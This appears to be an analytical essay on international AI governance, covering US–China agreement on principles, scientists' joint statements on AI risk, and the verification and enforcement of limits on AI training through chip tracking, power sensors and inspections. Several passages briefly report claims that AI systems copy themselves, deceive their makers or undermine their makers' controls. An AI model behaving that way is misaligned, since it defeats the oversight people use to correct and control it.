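Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations to find out whether they agreed on principles. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Guidelines that included it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
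| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

These numbers overstate the agreement. Under "transparency", some guidelines recommended that developers publish source code, and others that they disclose how they used data, what their systems could not do or how much money they had invested. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly wanted audits, while companies tended to propose technical fixes.

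The study also contains little evidence about China and the West. The United States and Britain produced more than a third of the documents, and the list of issuers includes no issuer from China and no national body from Africa or South America. One reason is that, according to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), the study covered only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

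*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly government policies and company papers. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them and judged how far the two sides agreed on each subject.

| Degree of agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting many groups |
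| Moderate | Bias, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity and others | Model evaluations, outside audits, licensing, watermarks and others |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, controls on inputs, liability and others |

China and the United States agreed more on what could go wrong than on what to do about it. Even on dangerous capabilities, they often described the problem differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In American documents, the test was how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could find online, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

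The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and much of the American material came from a Biden executive order that Donald Trump has since revoked. American principles can evidently change faster than states could negotiate a treaty, which is a problem for any agreement that depends on those principles.

Privacy is often given as an example of common ground. Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, writes that a Chinese industry alliance promised to collect personal data only where lawful and necessary, and that Beijing reportedly banned more than 100 apps over privacy in 2019. But she notes that China's surveillance of minorities falls far short of the principles its researchers have published. The word "privacy" can cover both rules that restrain companies and rules that restrain the state.

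In a 2020 paper, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and three Chinese colleagues argued that misunderstanding does more than real disagreement to prevent trust. One example was China's 2017 AI plan, which many Americans read as a bid for domination. An English translation said China would become "the" main centre of AI innovation in the world, but the former diplomat Fu Ying said the plan meant "a" main centre. Better translation would help with disputes like this, but not much with the one over chips, where the American and Chinese governments understand each other's aims quite well.

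The Moral Machine experiment seemed to reveal deeper differences between cultures. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) posted dilemmas online in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group or another. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

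These results came from internet volunteers rather than governments, and the game made them choose whom to kill, which regulators rarely have to do. A 2020 UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which European countries and Japan have adopted, sets out when a car using such a system must brake and how it must hand control back to the driver, without ranking lives. Countries can agree on safety requirements like these even if they disagree about whom a car should save.

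Diplomats have agreed easily on broad principles. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with more than 120 co-sponsors, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that China was one of them. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States supported. Both passed by consensus, meaning that no state asked for a vote. The American text put more emphasis on human rights, and the Chinese one called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which could be read as a complaint about American chip controls. Each government could accept the other's wording because neither resolution was binding or covered military AI.

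In the talks on autonomous weapons, many states support the principle of banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. But they still dispute which weapons and uses a rule should put in each group, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. In 2022 China proposed banning weapons that had no human involvement at all, could not be switched off and could evolve on their own, among other features. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban in those terms would barely restrict them.

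Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), a Cambridge team, are more hopeful about cooperation without common values. Their paper, *Pragmatic pluralism*, examined 327 documents from the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the G20. The four bodies had the same ten priorities but pursued them by different means. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favoured trials under a regulator's supervision, ASEAN wanted safeguards before a system came into use, and the G20 asked for more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues call these methods "functionally equivalent" and think diplomats should compare what rules achieve instead of asking every country to adopt the same ones.

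This is sensible advice for bias or education, where each country can use its own method and still benefit from the others' efforts. But the shared priorities are broad subjects, such as "digital transformation" and "gender equality", which countries can discuss without agreeing on them. On data, the report treats free movement across borders and national control as equivalent because each suits the countries that chose it, but a company moving data between those countries would face different rules. AI risk was not among the ten shared priorities. Letting each country choose its own approach could not work for a limit on AI training, because different limits would not impose the same restraint.

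### A shared fear

For the most demanding rules, a shared fear of the technology may matter more than shared principles. If a limit on training is an assurance problem, meaning that each government would keep to it if it were confident the other would too, then each needs to fear the technology and believe that the other does, because a rival that sees no danger will race to develop it.

Chinese and Western scientists have shown that they can agree on the danger of AI. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, leading computer scientists from Canada, China and the United States, began the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023. The series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and a Tsinghua University report on the latest meeting, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), describe five joint statements.

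| Meeting | Main point of the statement |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development could pose unacceptable risks to humanity |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, including AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power or deceives its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems already undermine their makers' controls, so red lines must be verifiable |
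| London, April 2026 | States face a common threat from people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons |

The London statement deals mainly with the threat from criminals and terrorists, not from states or from AI that escapes control. That fear is probably the easiest for rival governments to share, since all of them are potential victims. The text, which Tsinghua AIR (2026) published in full, gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination and calls for testing before release under a "legal compact".

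The signatories chose to attend meetings about AI safety, so they do not represent scientists in general, let alone governments. Some are influential, including Fu Ying, who signed several of the statements, and senior people at Chinese AI companies, such as Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, who signed the one in Beijing. Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Such a model could come near the Beijing red line on self-improvement, depending on how closely people supervised it. American developers also use their models to help build the next ones, so signing a statement has not stopped either side from moving towards self-improving AI.

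Concern about AI risk has nonetheless reached China's leaders. The Carnegie Endowment traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. In November 2023 China joined the United States and 26 other countries in the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) described as a "shared understanding" of the risks of frontier AI. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

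In November 2026, an essay signed Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of self-improvement, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could threaten human survival. *Qiushi* published a shorter version with the same warning on its website eleven days later. According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

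The same essay contrasts a Western emphasis on individual rights with developing countries' concern for the public interest and fair development. Because of this difference, states draw their red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and data in different places, and general agreement that AI should serve humanity does not turn into rules. The essay proposes letting each country choose its own way of governing AI and beginning with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. These projects might build trust, but they would do little about the threat to human survival that the essay describes earlier.

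Such warnings are hard to weigh, because a government that wanted its rival to slow down would have reason to sound frightened even if it wasn't. Restrictions on its own developers would be better evidence of concern, because it would be giving something up. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers describe, though a government could prepare for an accident and still race its rivals.

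In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population, and the question was about products rather than catastrophic risks. Still, the result suggests that the Chinese government is under less public pressure than the American government to restrict AI.

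### How much each rule needs

All five kinds of AI rule require some confidence that governments keep their promises, though none requires states to share a belief system. They differ in how much else the states need to have in common.

| Kind of rule | What the parties need to share | Where different values could cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of incidents | A wish to avoid accidents and misunderstandings | Whether political content counts as an incident |
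| Common testing methods | A list of dangers to test for | Tests for bias or harmful speech |
| Limits on military use | One narrow principle, in precise words | What "human control" requires |
| Controls on the spread of chips and models | A view of who should not have them | One side's partner may be the other's enemy |
| Limits on training more capable systems | A strong fear of the same outcome | When it is safe to resume, and on whose terms |

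Warnings and tests could start with dangers that both governments already recognise. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that frameworks in several countries are converging on testing for four dangers before release and reporting incidents promptly. New York's law gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and China's frameworks also require rapid reporting. Two governments could share reports on hacking or biological weapons and leave out speech.

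States can agree on military limits without sharing many moral views, but they need to agree closely on wording. The Lima statement covered only one decision, but under the broader Shenzhen understanding the two armies may have different ideas of what a commander must do in person. Controls on the spread of powerful models depend less on values than on alliances. Both governments would like to keep such models away from terrorists, but they would disagree about which states are dangerous.

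Limits on training are the unusual case. A permanent ban on superintelligence would need only a shared fear, since people of any creed can want to survive. But most proposals would halt development only until someone can build a superintelligence safely, and a safe system still has to follow somebody's instructions. The *Qiushi* essay proposes to shape AI with the "common values of all humanity", a phrase that Chinese leaders use and many Western governments distrust. Washington and Beijing could stop without agreeing whose values a superintelligence should have, but before restarting they would have to agree on that or on a way to share control.

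## Can compliance be checked without a world inspectorate?

If Washington and Beijing each suspected the other of carrying on in secret, their pause would collapse before they could argue about when to resume. In the repeated game described earlier, an agreement held only if each state could find a hidden project quickly enough. A rival's satellites, a rival's inspectors or an international agency could do the searching. None of these has to be an authority above states, but whoever checks must see enough to be sure, and states have often refused to allow that much access.

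### What inspectors might learn

A state can prove that it is complying by opening its bases and factories, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors have to see enough to deter cheating without giving their own side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods of rivalry that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

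After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors who wanted to be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the agency that had hidden the weapons programmes. That agency also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt.

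Coe and Vaynman also model how good the monitoring has to be. Suppose a secret programme has a chance λ of succeeding in each round, and the other side has a chance τ of detecting it before it succeeds. The programme costs *k* a round. *G* is what the cheat gains by succeeding instead of being caught, and *S* is the most the other side can offer as a reward for complying. If rounds are short enough to ignore discounting, a deal can hold if

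[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the other side detects the programme or because its success reveals it. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating for one round. With illustrative values of 10 for *S*, 40 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the condition gives these results.

| Chance that a secret programme succeeds in one round (λ) | Chance of detection needed in that round (τ) |
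|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 30% | No chance of detection is high enough |

A slow programme gives the other side many chances to notice it, so modest monitoring is enough. This helps explain why the great powers could limit battleships in 1922 without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks were. An AI project that could produce a decisive advantage in a few months would be at the bottom of the table.

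### Where AI falls

In 2023 Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe described two features of a technology that ease or worsen this trade-off. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access. The second is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, because inspectors learn more secrets when it is widely used. They classified 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform, some of which changed category over time.

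| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear technology: agreements with close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

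Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same category as cyber weapons and drones. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to tell which use it served could learn much else about its owner.

This is a strong argument against limits on how armies use AI, but a weaker one against limits on training. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which few organisations own, so it is closer to nuclear technology in the table. But a uranium enrichment plant does little else, whereas a large AI data centre may also be serving banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency. Inspectors would need to find out how much training was happening there without learning anything else. Much of the research on AI verification aims to make that possible.

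### Who caught the cheats

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles with inspections on the ground, and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later the two countries signed the SALT I agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers on each side, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Neither text provided for inspectors. Each side relied on "national technical means", chiefly its own satellites and radio intercepts, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles' move to underground silos, which looked nothing like the launch pads for civilian rockets.

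Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I therefore limited launchers, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on adding warheads. But in 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later.

Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, because many of the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on those terms. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had decided that their generals objected to inspections more to hide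 waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The two governments settled on narrower inspections by their own officials. At one Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Those leaders had come to power only in 1985. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

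The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991. American inspectors did not know that Moscow had already given some banned missiles to its allies in Eastern Europe. The transfers came to light in 1990. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 Washington relied on its own intelligence when it accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

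The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has more than 180 members and no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Governments later drafted inspection rules for the convention, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would put defence and trade secrets at risk.

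The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the nearest thing to a world inspectorate. Its inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and check cameras, but only in countries that have agreed to let them in. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would use the agency to steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The agency's best-known failure was in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme before 1991, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. They were checking the material Iraq had declared and had little power to look elsewhere. Since 1997 a further agreement has given the agency wider access in countries that accept it. The agency has also had successes, as in 1992, when its measurements showed that North Korea had not declared all its plutonium.

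Most of this evidence of cheating came from satellites, spies or defectors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the IAEA itself has often learned of violations from national agencies. Formal inspections still help because they limit where a state can cheat, so its rivals have less to search. But inspections last only as long as the host allows them. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002. Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty's transparency process in 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*).

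### What there is to measure in AI

Baker and colleagues, several of them at RAND, consider activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. An inspector would need to answer four questions about them:

- Did the developer really train and run its models in the way it reported?
- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed rules?
- Are the chips in known data centres doing any large job that nobody has declared?
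- Are there large data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that nobody has declared?

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of the four questions inspectors were worst at answering, so answering the other three well would not be enough.

Chips are the easiest part of this to count, because they are physical objects made in specialised factories. To check a training run, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work and see whether they got roughly the same result. They could also compare the number of operations a developer reported with the number its chips appeared to have performed. Deployment, when people use a finished model, would need similar checks on samples of the model's output. But it is harder to monitor, because inspectors would have to account for every copy.

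Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of checking, each of which could eventually answer all four questions by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of its work | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
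| Sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs of activity | Needs research and large-scale installation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely to inspectors | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about agreed subjects | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | In use already |

The verification methods that are ready to use depend on people disclosing what they know. The published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and it would be hard to keep so many people quiet. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a government that chose a small, loyal team. They may also work less well as AI takes over more of the research.

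Scher and Thiergart (2024) roughly estimate how soon the technical methods could be ready in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away. A secure processor in a tamper-proof case, fitted beside an existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Scher and Thiergart conclude that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. A government that wanted verification to start quickly would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections than one that had prepared.

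Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside it and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for answering users' questions, but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so the owner would reveal very little.

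The cost of checking compliance depends on whether existing chips can stay in use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so they also look at devices that engineers could add to old chips. Research funding has been far smaller. They found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of such devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

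### Tests in 2026

By 2026 researchers had begun to test the sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings as it trained or ran 17 AI models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The probe belongs to the inspector, so the result does not depend on what the chip's owner reports. But somebody has to install and guard the probe, and the researchers tested only one chip.

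Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a less intrusive method, a meter on the power supply of a whole facility. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator had not tried to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If each reading covers five minutes, a data centre that was not training a model would set off about three false alarms a day. This is manageable because a large training run lasts for weeks, so inspectors could wait to see whether the alarms continued.

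Other parts of the system are still only proposals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but it does not address undeclared data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international agreements rely on technology that does not yet exist at the necessary standard, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The 2026 experiments are encouraging for efforts to tell what known chips are doing, but they do not help to find unknown chips.

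### Will counting chips keep working?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say that finding hidden chips is the check most likely to fail first. New chips are fairly easy to follow because they depend on the same few suppliers that would give a chip club its leverage. Chips already sold are harder to follow. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with access to sales records should do better.

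Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of anything with more than 16 H100s. A site that small looks like any other building from above, so the coalition would have to find it through sales records, tips and inspections.

Small sites will also matter more as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s to train today. At a constant rate of progress, 16 chips could do the same job in the same time after this many years:

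| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.9 |
| 10 times | 2.8 |
| 60 times | 1.6 |

On these figures, satellite monitoring would fail well before the 16-chip limit became useless. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

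*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of two countries that pause. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly restarts, the faster it can reach the old frontier and the less time the other has to respond. In one example, the agreement could hold for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but a treaty with fixed inspection rules would get weaker every year.

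The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would slow this decline. Their coalition would also use its monitoring of medium-sized training runs to learn how quickly methods were improving and when to lower the limits. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They think inspections could instead ensure that governments understand each new ability, and prepare defences, before it spreads. That is a good reason to inspect if the danger is a cyberattack or a new pathogen. It is less reassuring to people who fear a system that nobody can control, because there may be no defence to prepare.

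### Two states or a neutral inspector?

The five kinds of AI rule differ in how much the United States and China could check for themselves.

| Kind of rule | What the two states could check themselves | What a neutral body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of incidents | Whether the other's warnings match their own intelligence | A shared record, if other countries joined |
| Common testing methods | Published results and models on sale | Confidential tests of unreleased models |
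| Limits on military use | Some effects on the battlefield | Little, because neither army would let it see enough |
| Controls on the spread of chips and models | Chip production, with help from the supplier countries | A register of chips in many countries, though not of copied models |
| Limits on training more capable systems | Large sites, through satellites and exchanged inspectors | Inspections in countries that would not admit American or Chinese officials |

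A bilateral limit on the largest training runs could work much like the INF Treaty. Each country would use its own intelligence to look for undeclared sites and send inspectors with jointly approved meters to the declared ones. Other governments could rely on the two rivals to watch each other, since each would have a strong motive to report the other's violations unless they had agreed to overlook them. A global limit would need inspectors whom most governments would admit, probably from an agency like the IAEA.

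Military rules are hard to check mainly because of what an inspector would have to see, whoever the inspector worked for. An army's own software may hold the only record of whether a person approved a strike. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for such technologies states should make rules about behaviour and watch for its effects, but then nobody can respond until the harm has happened.

A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the transparency–security trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state might doubt the inspector's impartiality or fear that a rival had planted spies among its staff, as happened in Iraq. Baker and colleagues add that a new agency would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. One compromise they propose is a national inspection office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct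 interviews.

Machines could do some of a neutral inspector's work. Two governments could jointly guard a small computing centre, where approved software would test a model and report only whether it passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has taken part in a pilot, with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, that used security features in existing chips to test models confidentially. AI agents might eventually conduct more flexible inspections, and their memories, unlike a human inspector's, could be wiped afterwards. Both governments would first have to trust the agent, and Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

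Inspectors will sometimes find something suspicious that falls short of proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and in serious cases demand that the operator switch off some of its chips for a time. They also suggest that other states could presume a violation if a government refused to cooperate. Without such a presumption, any state could escape inspection by refusing. But the presumption can be wrong, as it was with Iraq, which turned out to be protecting its ruler rather than a stock of weapons.

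## Can rules be enforced without a higher authority?

When a state is proven to have cheated on an agreement, someone has to respond to repair it, and without an authority above states, only the other parties can. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in a 1961 article titled "After Detection—What?" Scholars disagree about how often this problem arises, because some think states keep most of their promises without any threat of punishment.

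### Management or punishment

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case that punishment matters little. Chayes and Chayes argue that governments comply out of habit as well as interest. Reopening every decision takes officials' time, so ministries follow an existing rule unless they have a strong reason not to. Governments also help to write the treaties they sign, and can stay out of those that do not suit them. Chayes and Chayes treat this as a working assumption, because nobody can measure how often states comply. For example, it is not clear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

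They thought deliberate violations were infrequent and traced most breaches to other causes. Some treaties are vague or leave gaps. For example, trade rules banned import quotas, so American lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Some governments lack the capacity to do what they promised. A state can agree to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent, but power stations and drivers produce the gas, and regulating them takes money and skilled officials. Other promises take years to carry out. Sanctions do not address any of these causes, and they are expensive and hard to organise. The alternative, which other scholars call the managerial approach, is to settle disputes about meaning, help states that are struggling and make every state's conduct easier to see.

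Some AI rules would probably fail because their wording is unclear or because states lack the means to carry them out. The United States and China have not defined what it means for a person to be "involved" in a military decision. A small country that promised to stop unlicensed training might have no officials who could find a hidden cluster of chips. Clearer wording and technical help would do more than penalties in such cases.

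Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties, but argued that this may be because they choose treaties that require little of them. They gave the example of a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in a district that cut them by three-quarters make no more mistakes at concerts. Those orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's "depth", meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise do. SALT I left the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers roughly where it was, and SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so neither government needed much policing to keep to such terms.

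Their model shows why deeper treaties need stronger threats. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can respond to cheating by suspending the deal. A 5 per cent cut in tariffs holds if the suspension would last two rounds. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the suspension has to last longer. Even a threat to end the deal for good can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. The logic is the same as in the repeated game described earlier, except that the states also choose how much to promise.

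From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were several times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and almost every owner complied. Supporters of management credit the greater transparency. Downs and colleagues reply that transparency worked because a penalty followed. An equivalent AI rule would require chips or data centres to have certain features that inspectors can examine, instead of forbidding certain uses of a model.

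States can sometimes use trade law to penalise a superpower. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003, the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs. But a powerful state can also disable the procedure. Since 2019 the United States has left the organisation's appeals body without enough judges to hear cases, so a government that loses can file an appeal that nobody will decide.

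The INF Treaty and START are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because both made deep arms cuts with no provision for punishing violations. They answer that the Soviet Union was changing so much that nobody can tell what it would have done without the treaties. That is fair, but it makes their own claim harder to test. They also concede that changes in ideas, technology and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement has, though governments know little about how to bring them about.

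### Who signs a treaty

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the idea that treaties attract states already willing to comply. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein used the same records, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and found that much of the change came before signature. Among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed. This is not surprising, because the Fund generally wanted countries to remove their restrictions before signing. Von Stein concluded that the commitment itself had little power to constrain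 states.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing states and still restrain them later, when circumstances tempt them to break it. A government that reforms for years so that it can sign may have reformed partly because of the treaty. They also faulted von Stein's statistics. She had estimated the treaty's effect at 13 points rather than 27, but in their reanalysis, correcting for willingness to comply only reduced the effect from 16 points to 13. Most of the remaining difference came from her other choices, especially how she accounted for time. When Simmons and Hopkins compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, their estimate was close to the original.

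An AI treaty could look effective for the reason von Stein gives. Sierra Leone, one of the nine countries that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026, has no frontier developer, so its compliance will be weak evidence that the text restrains anyone. If the United States and China signed a limit on training after both had decided to slow down, the treaty would be tested when one of them changed its mind. Simmons and Hopkins expect a signature to make reversing course more damaging, because the government has staked its reputation on the treaty. *Strong States’ Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* argues that powerful states rarely suffer enough reputational damage for this to matter much.

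### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 studies gave enough detail for their results to be combined statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour, the researchers divided each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty.

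Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some coincided with worse outcomes. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for instance, was associated with more child labour.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. These mechanisms let a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific penalty. They report no such benefit from complaint procedures, oversight or transparency. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms.

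This supports Downs and colleagues more than Chayes and Chayes, who relied heavily on transparency. But the evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. The researchers measured how confident one can be that a treaty had an effect, not how large the effect was. A treaty with no measurable effect may have failed, or there may be too few good studies to detect an effect, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. States may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, which is the problem von Stein raised.

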